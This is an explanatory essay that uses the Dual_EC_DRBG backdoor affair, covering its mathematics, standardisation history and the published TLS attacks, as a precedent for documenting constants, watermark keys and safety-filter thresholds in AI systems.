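# Dual_EC_DRBG as a precedent for auditing undisclosed constants in AI safety components

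## Three kinds of number: constants, keys and thresholds

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns a short secret into a long stream of numbers that look random. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept it in a standard for federal computer systems from 2006 to 2014, and several makers of commercial security software and hardware built it into their products. The procedure uses two fixed values, P and Q, which NIST published without explaining their origin. They came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, and whoever picked them could have kept a secret that makes the stream predictable. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of seven outside experts who reviewed the affair, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had kept such a secret, according to his assessment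 in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

Companies that build AI systems also choose numbers that other people depend on. Some put a watermark, a hidden pattern determined by a secret key, into the text or images their models produce. Some run a safety filter that scores requests or answers for harm and acts when the score reaches a threshold. Outsiders seldom see the key or the threshold. What should a developer have to show about its choice of these numbers?

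The requirements for a number depend on what it is for. P and Q are public constants, and a public constant should hide no secret. A watermark key must be secret, and it should also be random and held only by known parties. A threshold is a policy choice that trades one kind of error for another. The experts who reviewed Dual EC wrote about cryptographic standards and had no reason to draw this distinction, so applying it to AI settings is an inference from their work.

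A derivation record is the evidence of how someone chose a number, including the method, the inputs, the people, the date and any later changes. NIST's closest term is "provenance". In the process rules it adopted after Dual EC, NIST (2016) committed to being transparent about the provenance of its cryptographic standards and to analysing any constants in a specification. Poor record-keeping had been part of the problem. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the reviewers, told the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that NIST staff had answered early doubts about the algorithm informally and tracked them incompletely, so years later they found it hard to document what they had decided and why. Ellen Richey, the chief risk officer of Visa, suggested something as simple as a project file with one accountable owner, showing who had raised an issue, when, and what became of it.

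### Public constants

A computer that follows fixed rules cannot produce randomness, so a pseudorandom generator starts from a seed, a string of bits made unpredictable by a physical source such as thermal noise or the seek times of a hard drive, and computes everything else. Barker and Kelsey (2015), in *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*, call the internal state the generator's memory, the stored values from which it computes its next output and next state. Anyone who learns the state can run the published algorithm to get later outputs, at least until fresh randomness enters. Barker and Kelsey therefore require that the seed and the values derived from it stay secret. They count an output bit as unpredictable if an adversary can guess it essentially no better than by chance. Software draws encryption keys from these generators, so a person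 who can predict the output can, as Felten notes, defeat most or all of the encryption in the system.

The generator releases its outputs, but nobody should be able to work out its state from them. Designers protect the state with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The one-way function in Dual EC is multiplication on an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation like y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo a prime number. This means that both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by the prime. A short formula takes two points on the curve and gives a third, called their sum. Multiplying a point by 13 means adding 13 copies of it.

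For example, with the prime 17 and the point G = (5, 1), doubling G gives 2G = (6, 3), doubling again gives 4G = (3, 1), and a third doubling gives 8G = (13, 7). Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, two additions then give 13G = (16, 4). Doubling keeps the work small even for enormous multipliers, since a multiplier with 256 binary digits needs at most 255 doublings and 255 additions.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut in the other direction. Given (5, 1) and (16, 4), a reader can recover the 13 by trial because this curve has only 19 points. A curve used in practice typically has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and the best general methods known for conventional computers need around 2¹²⁸ steps to find the multiplier. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about ten trillion years. A backdoor is a hidden property that gives anyone who knows a secret a power over the system that its users do not expect.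 According to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), the secret behind the presumed backdoor in Dual EC is a 78-digit number, about the size of 2²⁵⁶. Outsiders cannot feasibly find it by search, but someone who used that number to choose the constants would already know it.

Examining the finished values of P and Q cannot show whether they contain a backdoor. *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides by Kelsey from inside NIST, states that the generator is secure when P and Q are random, but that they can also be generated so as to insert a backdoor. On the curves the generator uses, every point except the identity, the curve's equivalent of zero, is a multiple of every other such point. Some multiplier therefore links P and Q however they were chosen, and a rigged pair differs from an honest one only in that somebody knows the multiplier.

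An unexplained constant does not prove bad faith either. In the 1970s the NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the published version contained unexplained changes to its S-boxes, the algorithm's central lookup tables. People suspected sabotage. Lipner recounts how academic cryptographers later discovered a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and concluded that the changes had protected DES against it. Users adopting either DES or Dual EC had an unexplained set of numbers and a reason to worry, and could distinguish the two cases only in hindsight.

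The derivation record for a constant must be public, and a stranger must be able to repeat the derivation. The record needs a method and inputs that reproduce the number, and some reason to believe that nobody tried many inputs until one gave a convenient result. Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, which are constants that come from a simple public rule, are an attempt to supply that reason. For Dual EC, Felten would have accepted a public ceremony at which NIST chose new values for P and Q by a verifiably random procedure. *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013), a warning from CERT/CC, a US centre that tracks software flaws, describes a similar option for individual users, who could generate their own parameters with known provenance but would then be outside the federal specification.

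NIST had a much weaker assurance. Lipner reports that the NSA had advised it that the constants came from a "secure, classified" process, which he allows may have been literally true. But while secrecy protects a key, it doesn't make a constant trustworthy, because users need to rule out an attack by the people who ran the classified process.

### Secret keys

A cryptographic key is a parameter that determines how a function operates, and it is useful only while the wrong people don't have it. It can fail because someone can guess it or because someone unexpected has a copy. As with a constant, you can't see either fault by looking at the number. A key that a careless programmer computed from the time of day can look as random as one from a good generator.

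*Recommendation for Cryptographic Key Generation* (Dang, Moody and colleagues, 2026), NIST's current draft, addresses guessing by requiring that every key be based, directly or through other keys, on the output of an approved random generator. It treats a key's strength as dependent on the algorithm that uses it, its size, the process that generated it and how people handled it afterwards. In its example, a 196-bit key comes from a generator that supports only 128 bits of security, so the key also supports only 128 bits, and an attacker needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to guess it instead of 2¹⁹⁶. Dual EC would be the extreme case, because a key of any length generated with it has almost no strength against a party that can predict the generator's output.

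A developer cannot document a key in the same way as a constant, because publishing the inputs used to derive it would let anyone recompute it. The record has to omit the value and describe how the key was produced and handled: which generator and device produced it, on what date, who could read it, where the copies are, and when a new key replaced it. Such records are routine in cryptography. NIST's general guidance on key management covers access control, inventories of keys and protection for their metadata, and Barker and Barker (2025) have drafted a further revision of it.

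Such a record is weaker evidence than a derivation that anyone can rerun, because a reader mostly has to trust the person who kept the log or an auditor who watched the developer generate the key. No log can prove that there isn't an extra copy of the key. NIST wrote its guidance for encryption, signatures and similar uses. Applying it to watermark keys is a small extrapolation, since a watermark key is also a secret parameter that could be guessable or held by the wrong people.

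### Thresholds

A classifier is a program, now usually a trained model, that sorts items into categories. A safety filter built on a classifier gives each request or answer a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like the harmful examples from its training. The score need not be a probability, and it has no effect until someone decides the score at which the filter acts.

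Suppose a filter handles a million requests, of which a thousand are harmful. With the threshold at 0.50, it stops 950 of the harmful requests but also 19,980 of the harmless ones. Its false-negative rate, the share of harmful requests it misses, is 5 per cent, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly stops, is 2 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.90 cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, or 999 requests, but raises the false-negative rate to 30 per cent, so the filter misses 300 harmful requests instead of 50. A better classifier can lower both rates at once, but moving the threshold lowers one only by raising the other. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement, as well as calculation, about how many legitimate requests it is acceptable to block to prevent one dangerous answer.

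A threshold of 0.90 doesn't hide a trapdoor, but it can be badly chosen. Somebody may have set it using test data unlike the real requests, or moved it to cut the cost of human review without checking what would then get through. Choosing it at random would make no sense, although random selection would clear a constant of suspicion and is required for a key. The record has to explain the choice of threshold, including the test data, the error rates at the chosen setting and at the alternatives, who approved it, and the date of each change. It also has to identify the version of the classifier, because after retraining a score of 0.90 may pick out quite different requests.

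The key length of DES is a close parallel from cryptography. It was public from the start, but four decades later nobody could look up what the people who chose it had expected to gain from a shorter key. Felten found that NIST has no written record of how the proposed length of 64 bits became 56, a change that weakened the standard and hastened its end. He knows of no technical justification for it. Lipner, who measures from the 128-bit key of IBM's earlier design, points out that a shorter key made the algorithm easier to build into the hardware of the time, and both may be right.

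### Committing to a hidden number

A company may have good reasons to keep a threshold private, such as preventing users from tuning their requests to land just below it. It can still bind itself to the number by publishing a commitment, which is a string of digits. The string works like a forecast sealed in an envelope and handed to a friend, who cannot read it but knows the writer can no longer alter it.

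The usual tool is a hash function, which turns an input of almost any length into a short output. Barker and Kelsey describe it as one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, and collision-free, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A developer can publish the hash of a value today and reveal the value later. Anyone can then hash the revealed value and check that it matches the published hash.

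Hashing a threshold on its own does not keep it secret, even though the hash function is one-way. There are only 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00, so an outsider can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which result matches the published one. The developer can prevent this by joining the threshold to a long random string, hashing the two together, and keeping the string secret until the reveal. With a string of 256 random bits, the outsider would have to guess the string as well as the threshold. The developer is still bound to the original threshold, because switching to another, such as 0.60, would require finding a collision, in this case a second string that produces the same hash when joined to the new threshold.

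A dated commitment of this kind fixes what the number was and when. It doesn't show that the number was sensible or that the filter in service uses it. A company could commit to 0.90 and run the filter at 0.99. In some settings, zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about a hidden value without revealing anything else about it, can supply part of that evidence. The random string must also come from an unpredictable generator, because anyone who can predict the generator's output can find the number in at most 101 guesses.

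## How two constants made Dual_EC_DRBG's output predictable

Dual EC gets its name from the two curve points, P and Q, that it multiplies by the same secret number. That number is the state, s, and a random seed sets its first value. On P-256, the smallest of the three curves that NIST's *SP 800-90* (2007) specifies for the generator, s is 256 bits long. Each round then needs two formulas:

- output = x(sQ), without its top 16 bits
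- next state = x(sP)

Here x( ) means the first coordinate of a point. A coordinate on P-256 has 256 bits, and each round releases 240 of them, or 30 bytes. A program that requests more than that gets several 30-byte blocks in a row.

NIST argued that an adversary who sees an output cannot find the state behind it without working out the multiplier s from the points Q and sQ, which is infeasible on these curves. The argument is correct, but an eavesdropper needs only the next state to predict later outputs.

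Two Microsoft researchers described the shortcut at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, considered someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ. If that person recovers the point sQ from an output block, one multiplication gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The person never learns s, but can now run the generator forwards. Getting back to earlier states would still mean solving the hard problem.

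The 19-point curve from the previous section, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, is small enough to check by hand. Let P = (5, 1) and Q = (9, 16). Then 4Q = P, so d is 4. If the state is 2, the output is the first coordinate of 2Q = (7, 11), which is 7. An eavesdropper who sees the 7 can put it into the curve's equation and find two possible points, (7, 6) and (7, 11). Multiplying them by 4 gives (6, 14) and (6, 3). Both have first coordinate 6, so the next state must be 6. The eavesdropper can then compute the first coordinate of 6Q, which is 13, and so knows the next output before the generator produces it.

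As the previous section explained, some such d exists however the points were chosen. Whether anybody knows it depends on how Q was chosen, because P was already the curve's standard base point. A designer could pick Q at random without learning how it relates to P, or could multiply P by a random number to get Q and so know the relation. Each multiplier gives a different point, so both methods produce every possible Q with the same probability, and nobody can tell from Q's coordinates which method was used. The validation tests NIST prescribed compare a product's output with the expected output for known inputs, and a generator with a rigged Q passes them.

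### The sixteen missing bits

A real eavesdropper sees 240 bits of the coordinate and has to guess the other 16, which leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities. About half of these are not the coordinate of any point on the curve. Each of the remaining 32,768 or so gives a pair of mirror-image points, like (7, 6) and (7, 11) above, that lead to the same next state. The holder of d computes a candidate state from each pair, uses it to predict the generator's next output, and compares the prediction with the actual output.

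Shumow and Ferguson tried this with their own Q, for which they knew the secret. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output, one full block and two bytes of the next, were enough to identify the state. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, expected one or two candidates to survive a two-byte comparison and never found more than three. A little more output identifies the right one. The programmer Aris Adamantiadis published a demonstration in December 2013, and Checkoway and colleagues wrote a faster version that completed the search in about 3.7 seconds on one processor core.

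NIST dropped 16 bits from each coordinate to remove a statistical flaw. Only about half of all 256-bit strings are coordinates of points, so someone who saw 255 bits of a full coordinate could work out the last one about half the time. NIST recommended removing at least 13 bits and rounding up so that whole bytes remained. It estimated that the remaining 240 bits contain 239.99999 bits of randomness, but that estimate doesn't apply to someone who knows d.

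Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half the coordinate instead. With 128 bits missing, someone who knew d would have to test up to 2¹²⁸ candidates, roughly as much work as computing d from P and Q, so knowing d would no longer help. NIST had considered dropping more bits but argued that this would slow the generator down and that the best available theorem on how evenly the coordinates are spread becomes weaker as fewer bits remain. A weaker provable guarantee is not evidence that shorter outputs are less even, and Shumow and Ferguson cited other mathematical results in favour of keeping half. Checkoway and colleagues put Dual EC at about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the same standard even after every known optimisation, so anyone who chose it had already accepted a slow generator.

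The standard allowed implementers to release fewer bits per block, though NIST advised releasing the maximum. In 2006, outside cryptographers reported that the released bits were still measurably biased. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) observe in *Dual EC* that the obvious fix was to release far fewer bits, which would also have closed a backdoor that had not yet been widely discussed.

### The step added in 2007

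NIST published the standard in June 2006 and revised it in March 2007, and the revision matters to anyone who holds d. A program can mix extra data, such as the time of day, into the state whenever it requests random numbers. The generator hashes this additional input to a number h and XORs it with the state s. XOR, written ⊕, compares two numbers bit by bit and puts a 1 wherever they differ. In the 2006 version, the next state after a one-block request was x((s ⊕ h)P).

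Additional input defeats this shortcut, because the holder of d can still recover the point sP from the output but now needs (s ⊕ h)P. If the generator had used ordinary addition, the holder could have computed hP and added it, since sP + hP = (s + h)P. XOR has no such rule because it ignores carries. For example, 6 + 3 is 9, but 6 ⊕ 3 is 5. The holder therefore cannot get from sP to (s ⊕ h)P, even when the additional input is known exactly. The shortcut works again if a single request yields more than 30 bytes, because the additional input enters only at the start of a request and later blocks are computed without it.

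In 2007 NIST added another multiplication at the end of every request, which replaces s with x(sP) before any new input arrives. The holder of d can compute this new value, combine it with a guess at the input, and continue predicting the output. Additional input now protects the user only if it is hard to guess.

Barker (2007), in *Revisions to NIST Special Publications*, announced that the step had been "inadvertently omitted" and was needed for backtracking resistance, which means that an attacker who obtains the current state should not be able to reconstruct earlier output. The 2006 version had a small gap in this protection, since the state left in memory after a request was the one that had produced the last block. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a web analysis by cryptographers, objects that NIST could have closed the gap with less computation by computing the output before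 updating the state. The cryptographers say it is unclear whether anyone meant the revision to repair the backdoor, but their theory is that the NSA noticed the problem with additional input and persuaded NIST to fix it. The official explanation fits the same facts, and none of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues later carried out depended on the added step.

### Attacks on working software

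Knowing d helps an attacker only if some of the generator's output becomes public while other output stays secret. This happens in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. When a browser connects, the server sends two unencrypted values, a session ID of up to 32 bytes and a "server random" that contains 28 random bytes. The server also generates a secret number that both sides use to derive their encryption keys. If all of these come from Dual EC, an attacker who knows d can use the visible values to work out the secret one.

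Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, doubted in a May 2014 talk that the attack would work in practice. Bernstein and colleagues quote him as saying that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show that they could recover real data, and that "No one has done it yet." Checkoway and colleagues had posted such an experiment the month before.

The researchers studied four libraries of cryptographic code that other software relies on: RSA's BSAFE for C and C++, RSA's BSAFE for Java, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL's government-certified module. Since they did not know d for the official points, they replaced Q in each library with a point for which they did know it. In OpenSSL, they also had to fix a self-test bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as it started. They then recorded connections as a passive eavesdropper would, recovered the keys and decrypted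 the traffic. In the worst case, the attack took the following times on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library and situation | Consecutive output bytes visible | Worst-case time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31–60 | 0.04 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 63.96 |
| SChannel, earlier connection also recorded | 28 | 62.97 |
| SChannel, one connection only | 30 on average | 182.64 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only the microsecond unknown | 32 | 0.02 |
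| Repaired OpenSSL, process number also unknown | 32 | 83.32 |

Most of the spread in attack times comes from small programming decisions unrelated to P and Q. The Java version of BSAFE exposed only the 28 bytes of the server random, which left four bytes of the coordinate to guess instead of two and made the search 65,536 times larger. The C version saved unused bytes from one request for the next, so the session ID and the server random formed one continuous run of 60 bytes that always contained a complete block. The eavesdropper did not know where the block began and had to try 30 positions, but this was far less work than guessing two more bytes, and the attack on the C version took about two seconds.

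SChannel generated its secret key before the server random, so an eavesdropper had to start from an earlier connection or from the session ID. SChannel replaced the session ID's first four bytes with their remainder after division by 20,000. More than 200,000 original values could produce each remainder, which lengthened the search to about three hours. Microsoft also tried to implement the 2007 step, but its code computed the extra state and then discarded it. Because SChannel supplied no additional input, this mistake made the attack slightly faster.

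The repaired OpenSSL was the only implementation in the study that offered real resistance to the attack. An attacker could recover the state almost at once from its 32-byte session ID, but the library added fresh input before every request: the time to the microsecond, the process number and a counter. With only the microsecond unknown, an attacker had about a million possibilities to try, and the attack took around a second. If the process number was also unknown, the attack took 83 minutes, and each unknown bit of the counter doubled that time. On a busy server that had been running for months, the attack might have become impractical.

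Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack on the other libraries would cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. An eavesdropper could store traffic and decrypt it years later. If a server signed its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common algorithms, breaking the encryption of a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which allowed an active attacker to impersonate it.

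The number of real connections exposed is much less certain. Dual EC was the default generator in both BSAFE libraries but not in Windows, and the unrepaired OpenSSL module could not run it. In a scan that got usable replies from 21.8 million servers, Checkoway and colleagues found signs of SChannel on 2.7 million and of the Java version of BSAFE on 720. They could not recognise the C version in its default configuration, which was the easiest to attack, or tell which Windows servers had Dual EC switched on.

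A proposed addition to TLS would have removed most of the differences between libraries. In 2008 Eric Rescorla, of the company RTFM, and Margaret Salter, of the NSA, proposed Extended Random, which let both sides of a connection exchange much longer public random values. They wrote that the US Department of Defense wanted these values to be at least twice as long as the security level, or 256 bits for 128-bit security, but TLS provided only 224. Bernstein and colleagues found no security benefit in the change. A server could generate a billion billion of the existing values with less than one chance in 10³¹ of repeating one. However, the extra bytes would cut the search for someone holding d from about 2³¹ candidates to 2¹⁵, and would make attacks feasible on the two larger curves.

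The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal. Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in the Java version of BSAFE, but a single setting disabled that code, and they had no evidence in 2014 that RSA had ever shipped a version with it enabled. Their attack times do not rely on the proposal.

### Whether anyone kept the secret

Mathematics and experiment show that d exists and that anyone who knew it could read traffic protected by Dual EC, but they don't show that anyone does know it. The 2014 attacks succeeded using a secret the researchers had generated themselves, and nobody has published the one for the official points. Shumow and Ferguson wrote that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor, only pointing out that they did not know how Q had been chosen. Checkoway and colleagues measured the damage someone who knew d could do, but did not assess how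 likely it was that anyone knew it.

Bernstein and colleagues go further and treat Dual EC as part of a deliberate attack, based mainly on leaked NSA documents and the behaviour of the people who promoted the standard. The technical record is consistent with that view. The large output blocks, the 2007 step and Extended Random would all have made the output easier to predict for someone who knew d. But each also came with a stated reason, good or bad, and a designer could have generated Q from a random multiplier and then discarded the multiplier.

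Knowing d is easier to prove than not knowing it. Someone who knows d could prove it by publishing the number, since anyone can multiply Q by d and check whether the result is P. An honest designer who had destroyed d, or had never known it, would have no comparable proof without a record of how Q was made.

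## How the constants were standardised, questioned and withdrawn

Twenty months before NIST published the standard, one of its two listed authors, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, asked where Q came from. He emailed the question on 27 October 2004 to Don Johnson of the security company Entrust, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer. Johnson replied within half an hour that P was the curve's usual base point and that "Q is (in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could also have been a canonical point, one generated by a fixed public rule, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

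On an elliptic curve, a private key is a number, and the public key is the base point multiplied by that number. Whoever makes Q the way Johnson described can therefore predict the generator's output. Johnson also reported that the NSA had vetoed a method that would have made this much harder. Bernstein and colleagues, who reprint the exchange, find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for telling Johnson to keep quiet. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not recognised the exchange's significance at the time.

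Johnson's email gives little detail about how Q was derived. He does not say who made Q or when, and his phrase "in essence" allows for some other procedure. He also does not say whether he had seen anyone make Q or had only heard about it.

### The drafting committees

NIST was in a poor position to press the question. Dual EC had first entered the draft of a different standard, X9.82, in 2003, under a banking-standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). NIST and the NSA did much of the work on that draft, and NIST later used essentially the same text in its own publication. According to Felten's assessment for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST had no elliptic-curve experts on its staff at the time. In one internal draft, Kelsey marked a passage on generators of this type "here's the limit of my competence" and asked Johnson,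 or "one of the NSA guys", to look it over.

Few outsiders could contribute, because ANSI sells its standards and the price of membership keeps most universities out. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) see the choice of venue as a clever move by the NSA to avoid early public examination. This is less certain given that the committee began work on X9.82 in 1998, five years before Dual EC was added to it.

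Events at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are harder to explain as routine. In 2003, 19 of 24 voting countries approved an ISO draft on random-number generation that did not contain Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement, which included Dual EC with the same P and Q. Bernstein and colleagues report that ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005, a year before NIST did.

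By then at least two people in the ANSI discussions, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, knew what a rigged Q could do. Certicom, a Canadian company with patents on elliptic-curve cryptography, filed a provisional patent application in their names on 21 January 2005. It explained how someone who knew the relation between the two points could recover the generator's state, and it proposed that "trusted law enforcement agents" might use this knowledge as an "escrow key". It also described ways to choose the points, such as hashing a public seed, so that nobody would have the key.

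Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* traces the application through the files of the US patent office. In spring 2005 the office referred it to the Department of Defense to consider whether publication would harm national security. An NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy in February 2006, and the World Intellectual Property Organization published the full text that July, a month after NIST issued its standard. A clear public explanation of the backdoor therefore existed thirteen months before Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

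Certicom did nothing to publicise the patent application, and few people knew of it until December 2013. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He had expected the greater publicity in 2007 to make NIST and the ANSI committee withdraw the default points.

The filing shows that someone at the NSA had a description of the backdoor by February 2006. The patent reviewer may not have told the algorithm's designers, but they heard about the problem anyway because Ferguson raised it with the ANSI committee in 2005. The decision not to request secrecy is weak evidence either way, because an agency with nothing to hide would have let the application through, and one that wanted to avoid drawing attention to it might have done the same.

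In 2006 NIST also received a reason to reject Dual EC that was unrelated to who chose Q. In March, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the output bits were more biased than Johnson's workshop slides had indicated. He thought the practical effect was modest but the flaw was unacceptable in a generator based on number theory. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of the Technical University of Eindhoven improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

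The deadline for comments was 1 February, but NIST acted on comments that arrived on 3 February and 31 March, the later set from Johnson, and was still editing the text in May. It published the standard in June without fixing the bias. Felten reports that the NSA told NIST no fix was necessary and that NIST accepted this. Releasing fewer bits per block would have removed the bias and also closed the backdoor (see the previous section).

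### The rule on replacement points

According to Kelsey's later account, the NSA answered Ferguson's warning by saying that it had generated P and Q in a secure, classified way. The agency said it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

NIST accepted the compromise and added an appendix that explained how to make new points verifiably at random, but it advised readers against doing so, "to avoid using potentially weak points". Under another clause of the standard, only the listed curves and points "shall be used in applications requiring certification under FIPS 140-2". Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes both clauses. The certification rule was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, and the committee did not change it when it added the option of using other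 points.

FIPS 140-2 was the Federal Information Processing Standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that do a product's encryption. Under a NIST programme that began in 1995, laboratories test modules against the standard, and civilian federal agencies buy modules that have passed. Dual EC appeared in a Special Publication, which is formally a guideline, although Kostyuk and Landau call it a FIPS. The certification rule mattered more to companies that wanted to sell to the government than whether Dual EC was in a guideline or a FIPS.

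The standard required anyone who brought new points to derive them by the verifiable procedure and run an extra self-test when the generator started. Felten points out that NIST required no such check of the default P and Q, which came from the NSA and which nearly everyone would use.

New points would not have protected every user. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven and another reviewer, observed that the standard required vendors to build the points into their code or hardware, so a customer who distrusted the NSA would have had to trust the vendor instead. He added that a second set of points would probably have delayed certification. Certicom's patents on methods of generating alternative points were a further obstacle.

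The argument for keeping the NSA's points was that users had already invested in them, which Preneel thought very weak. Two computers need the same encryption algorithm to talk to each other, but not the same random-number generator, so NIST could have recommended a new Q without breaking any existing device or invalidating its certificate. According to Felten, some of that investment arose because some companies began to implement Dual EC from the ANSI committee's draft, and those implementations then became an argument against changing the text.

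In December 2013 Kelsey said that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever used the procedure for generating new points. The firewall maker Juniper did run Dual EC with a different Q, but published no evidence of where that Q came from.

### What a certificate covered

A laboratory only checked a product's output against expected values, so a certificate meant that the product computed the algorithm correctly with the official points. An attack by someone who held the secret behind those points relied on that correct computation. The laboratory had no reason to ask where Q came from, and nobody gave it a document it could have used to check Q's origin.

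NIST told the reviewers in 2014 that more than 50 certified modules contained Dual EC. It cautioned that this did not mean the algorithm was widely used, because many modules offered it only as one of several options. A federal certificate could still lead a buyer to think somebody had vetted the whole design.

Certification also missed an ordinary fault, the self-test bug that stopped Dual EC from running in the government-certified version of OpenSSL. Bernstein and colleagues infer that probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in that library, though they acknowledge that some users may have fixed the bug without telling anyone.

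### "No evidence"

The question of Q's origin reached a wider public after Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007, when Schneier (2007) described their finding to readers of *Wired*. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, he complained that the standard nowhere explained its constants. He did not claim to know who, if anyone, had the secret numbers behind them. He wrote that the NSA might have them, or an NSA employee acting alone, or someone at NIST or on the ANSI committee, and that "maybe nobody does".

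At the end of November, NIST wrote to Schneier that it would keep the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". Felten quotes slightly different wording from another file among the papers NIST later released, but the reasoning is the same. Preneel called the answer evasive. He thought NIST should have found out who generated P and Q and told the public.

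NIST had part of the answer in its own files. If Johnson's email was accurate, a private key for Q had existed when somebody made the point, and the only open question was whether that person had kept it. The people who drafted the letter may not have known about the email or, like Kelsey, may not have understood it.

NIST's more fundamental mistake was asking the wrong question. Kostyuk and Landau note that it asked whether somebody had corrupted the algorithm, found no evidence of this and went ahead, when it should have asked whether somebody could have corrupted it. A NIST staff member first made this point, telling the reviewers that the agency had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" instead of "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could have a trapdoor?"

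A rigged Q looks the same as an honest one, so NIST learned almost nothing from finding no evidence of a trapdoor. But mathematics can show whether a trapdoor is possible, and the people drafting the standard knew from 2005 that one was. Felten argues that including the algorithm would have been a mistake even if NIST had been certain that the NSA was honest, because the suspicion alone was enough to put people off the standard.

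Asking the stricter question can lead a standards body to reject a sound design. If NIST's predecessor had asked it about DES in the 1970s, it might have refused the unexplained changes to the S-boxes, which turned out to make the cipher stronger. For Dual EC, however, NIST could easily have taken the precaution by generating a new Q through a public procedure, shortening the output, or leaving out the generator, which was far slower than the three others in the same document.

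### The reports of 2013 and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme called SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling, which aimed in part to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". The *Times* also reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. The newspaper said the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard through the international body "a challenge in finesse".

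The article did not at first name Dual EC, but cryptographers recognised it from the description, and the *Times* identified it a few days later. Nobody can tell from the programme's stated aims how the agency made Q. The direct link to Dual EC depends on the newspaper's reading of the memos.

NIST responded within days by strongly advising against using Dual EC and reopening the standard for comment. On 21 April 2014 it issued a draft without the algorithm, and according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* the final revised text followed on 24 June 2015. NIST had examined the same mathematics eight years earlier and declined to act, but its view of the NSA had since changed.

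Cryptographers were more surprised that people were still using the algorithm than that it had a backdoor. Most had considered it dead since 2007. Yet RSA Security, one of the best-known companies in the field, had made it the default in BSAFE. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set Dual EC as BSAFE's preferred method. Kostyuk and Landau, citing the same report, say that RSA's business staff made the decision, not its technologists.

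Green (2017), in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, describes RSA's response as an unclear sort of denial. He also concedes that a company could have adopted Dual EC innocently because it was a NIST standard. If the Reuters account is right, the payment shows that the NSA wanted the algorithm in commercial products, but not that anyone at RSA knew about a backdoor.

### Intent or blunder

Former and serving NSA officials have given partial accounts. Richard George was technical director of the agency's Information Assurance Directorate, the side that protects American systems, from 2003 to 2011. In his May 2014 talk, he said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and therefore needed it in the standard. He recalled assuring the standard's writers that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow", and telling them that other users could put in whatever parameters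 they liked.

His story fits the request to certify existing devices and explains why the agency did not mind a slow algorithm, but it fits other facts badly. Dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual EC, and if Reuters is right, the agency paid to make it the default in one of them. A vendor that needed a federal certificate could make little use of the freedom to choose other parameters. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule, the payment or the instruction to Johnson.

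In early 2015, Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, expressed regret in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency had not stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers found that it could contain a trapdoor. He did not admit that anyone had planted a trapdoor or kept a secret.

There is a serious argument that the flaw was a blunder. In 2007 even Schneier could not understand why the NSA was so insistent on including the algorithm in the standard. He thought it was too public and obvious to be a trapdoor, and too slow for anyone to choose willingly. On this view, a capable intelligence agency would have hidden its work better. The next six years weaken the argument, because vendors kept shipping the algorithm and laboratories kept certifying it even though the flaw was obvious to specialists who read conference talks.

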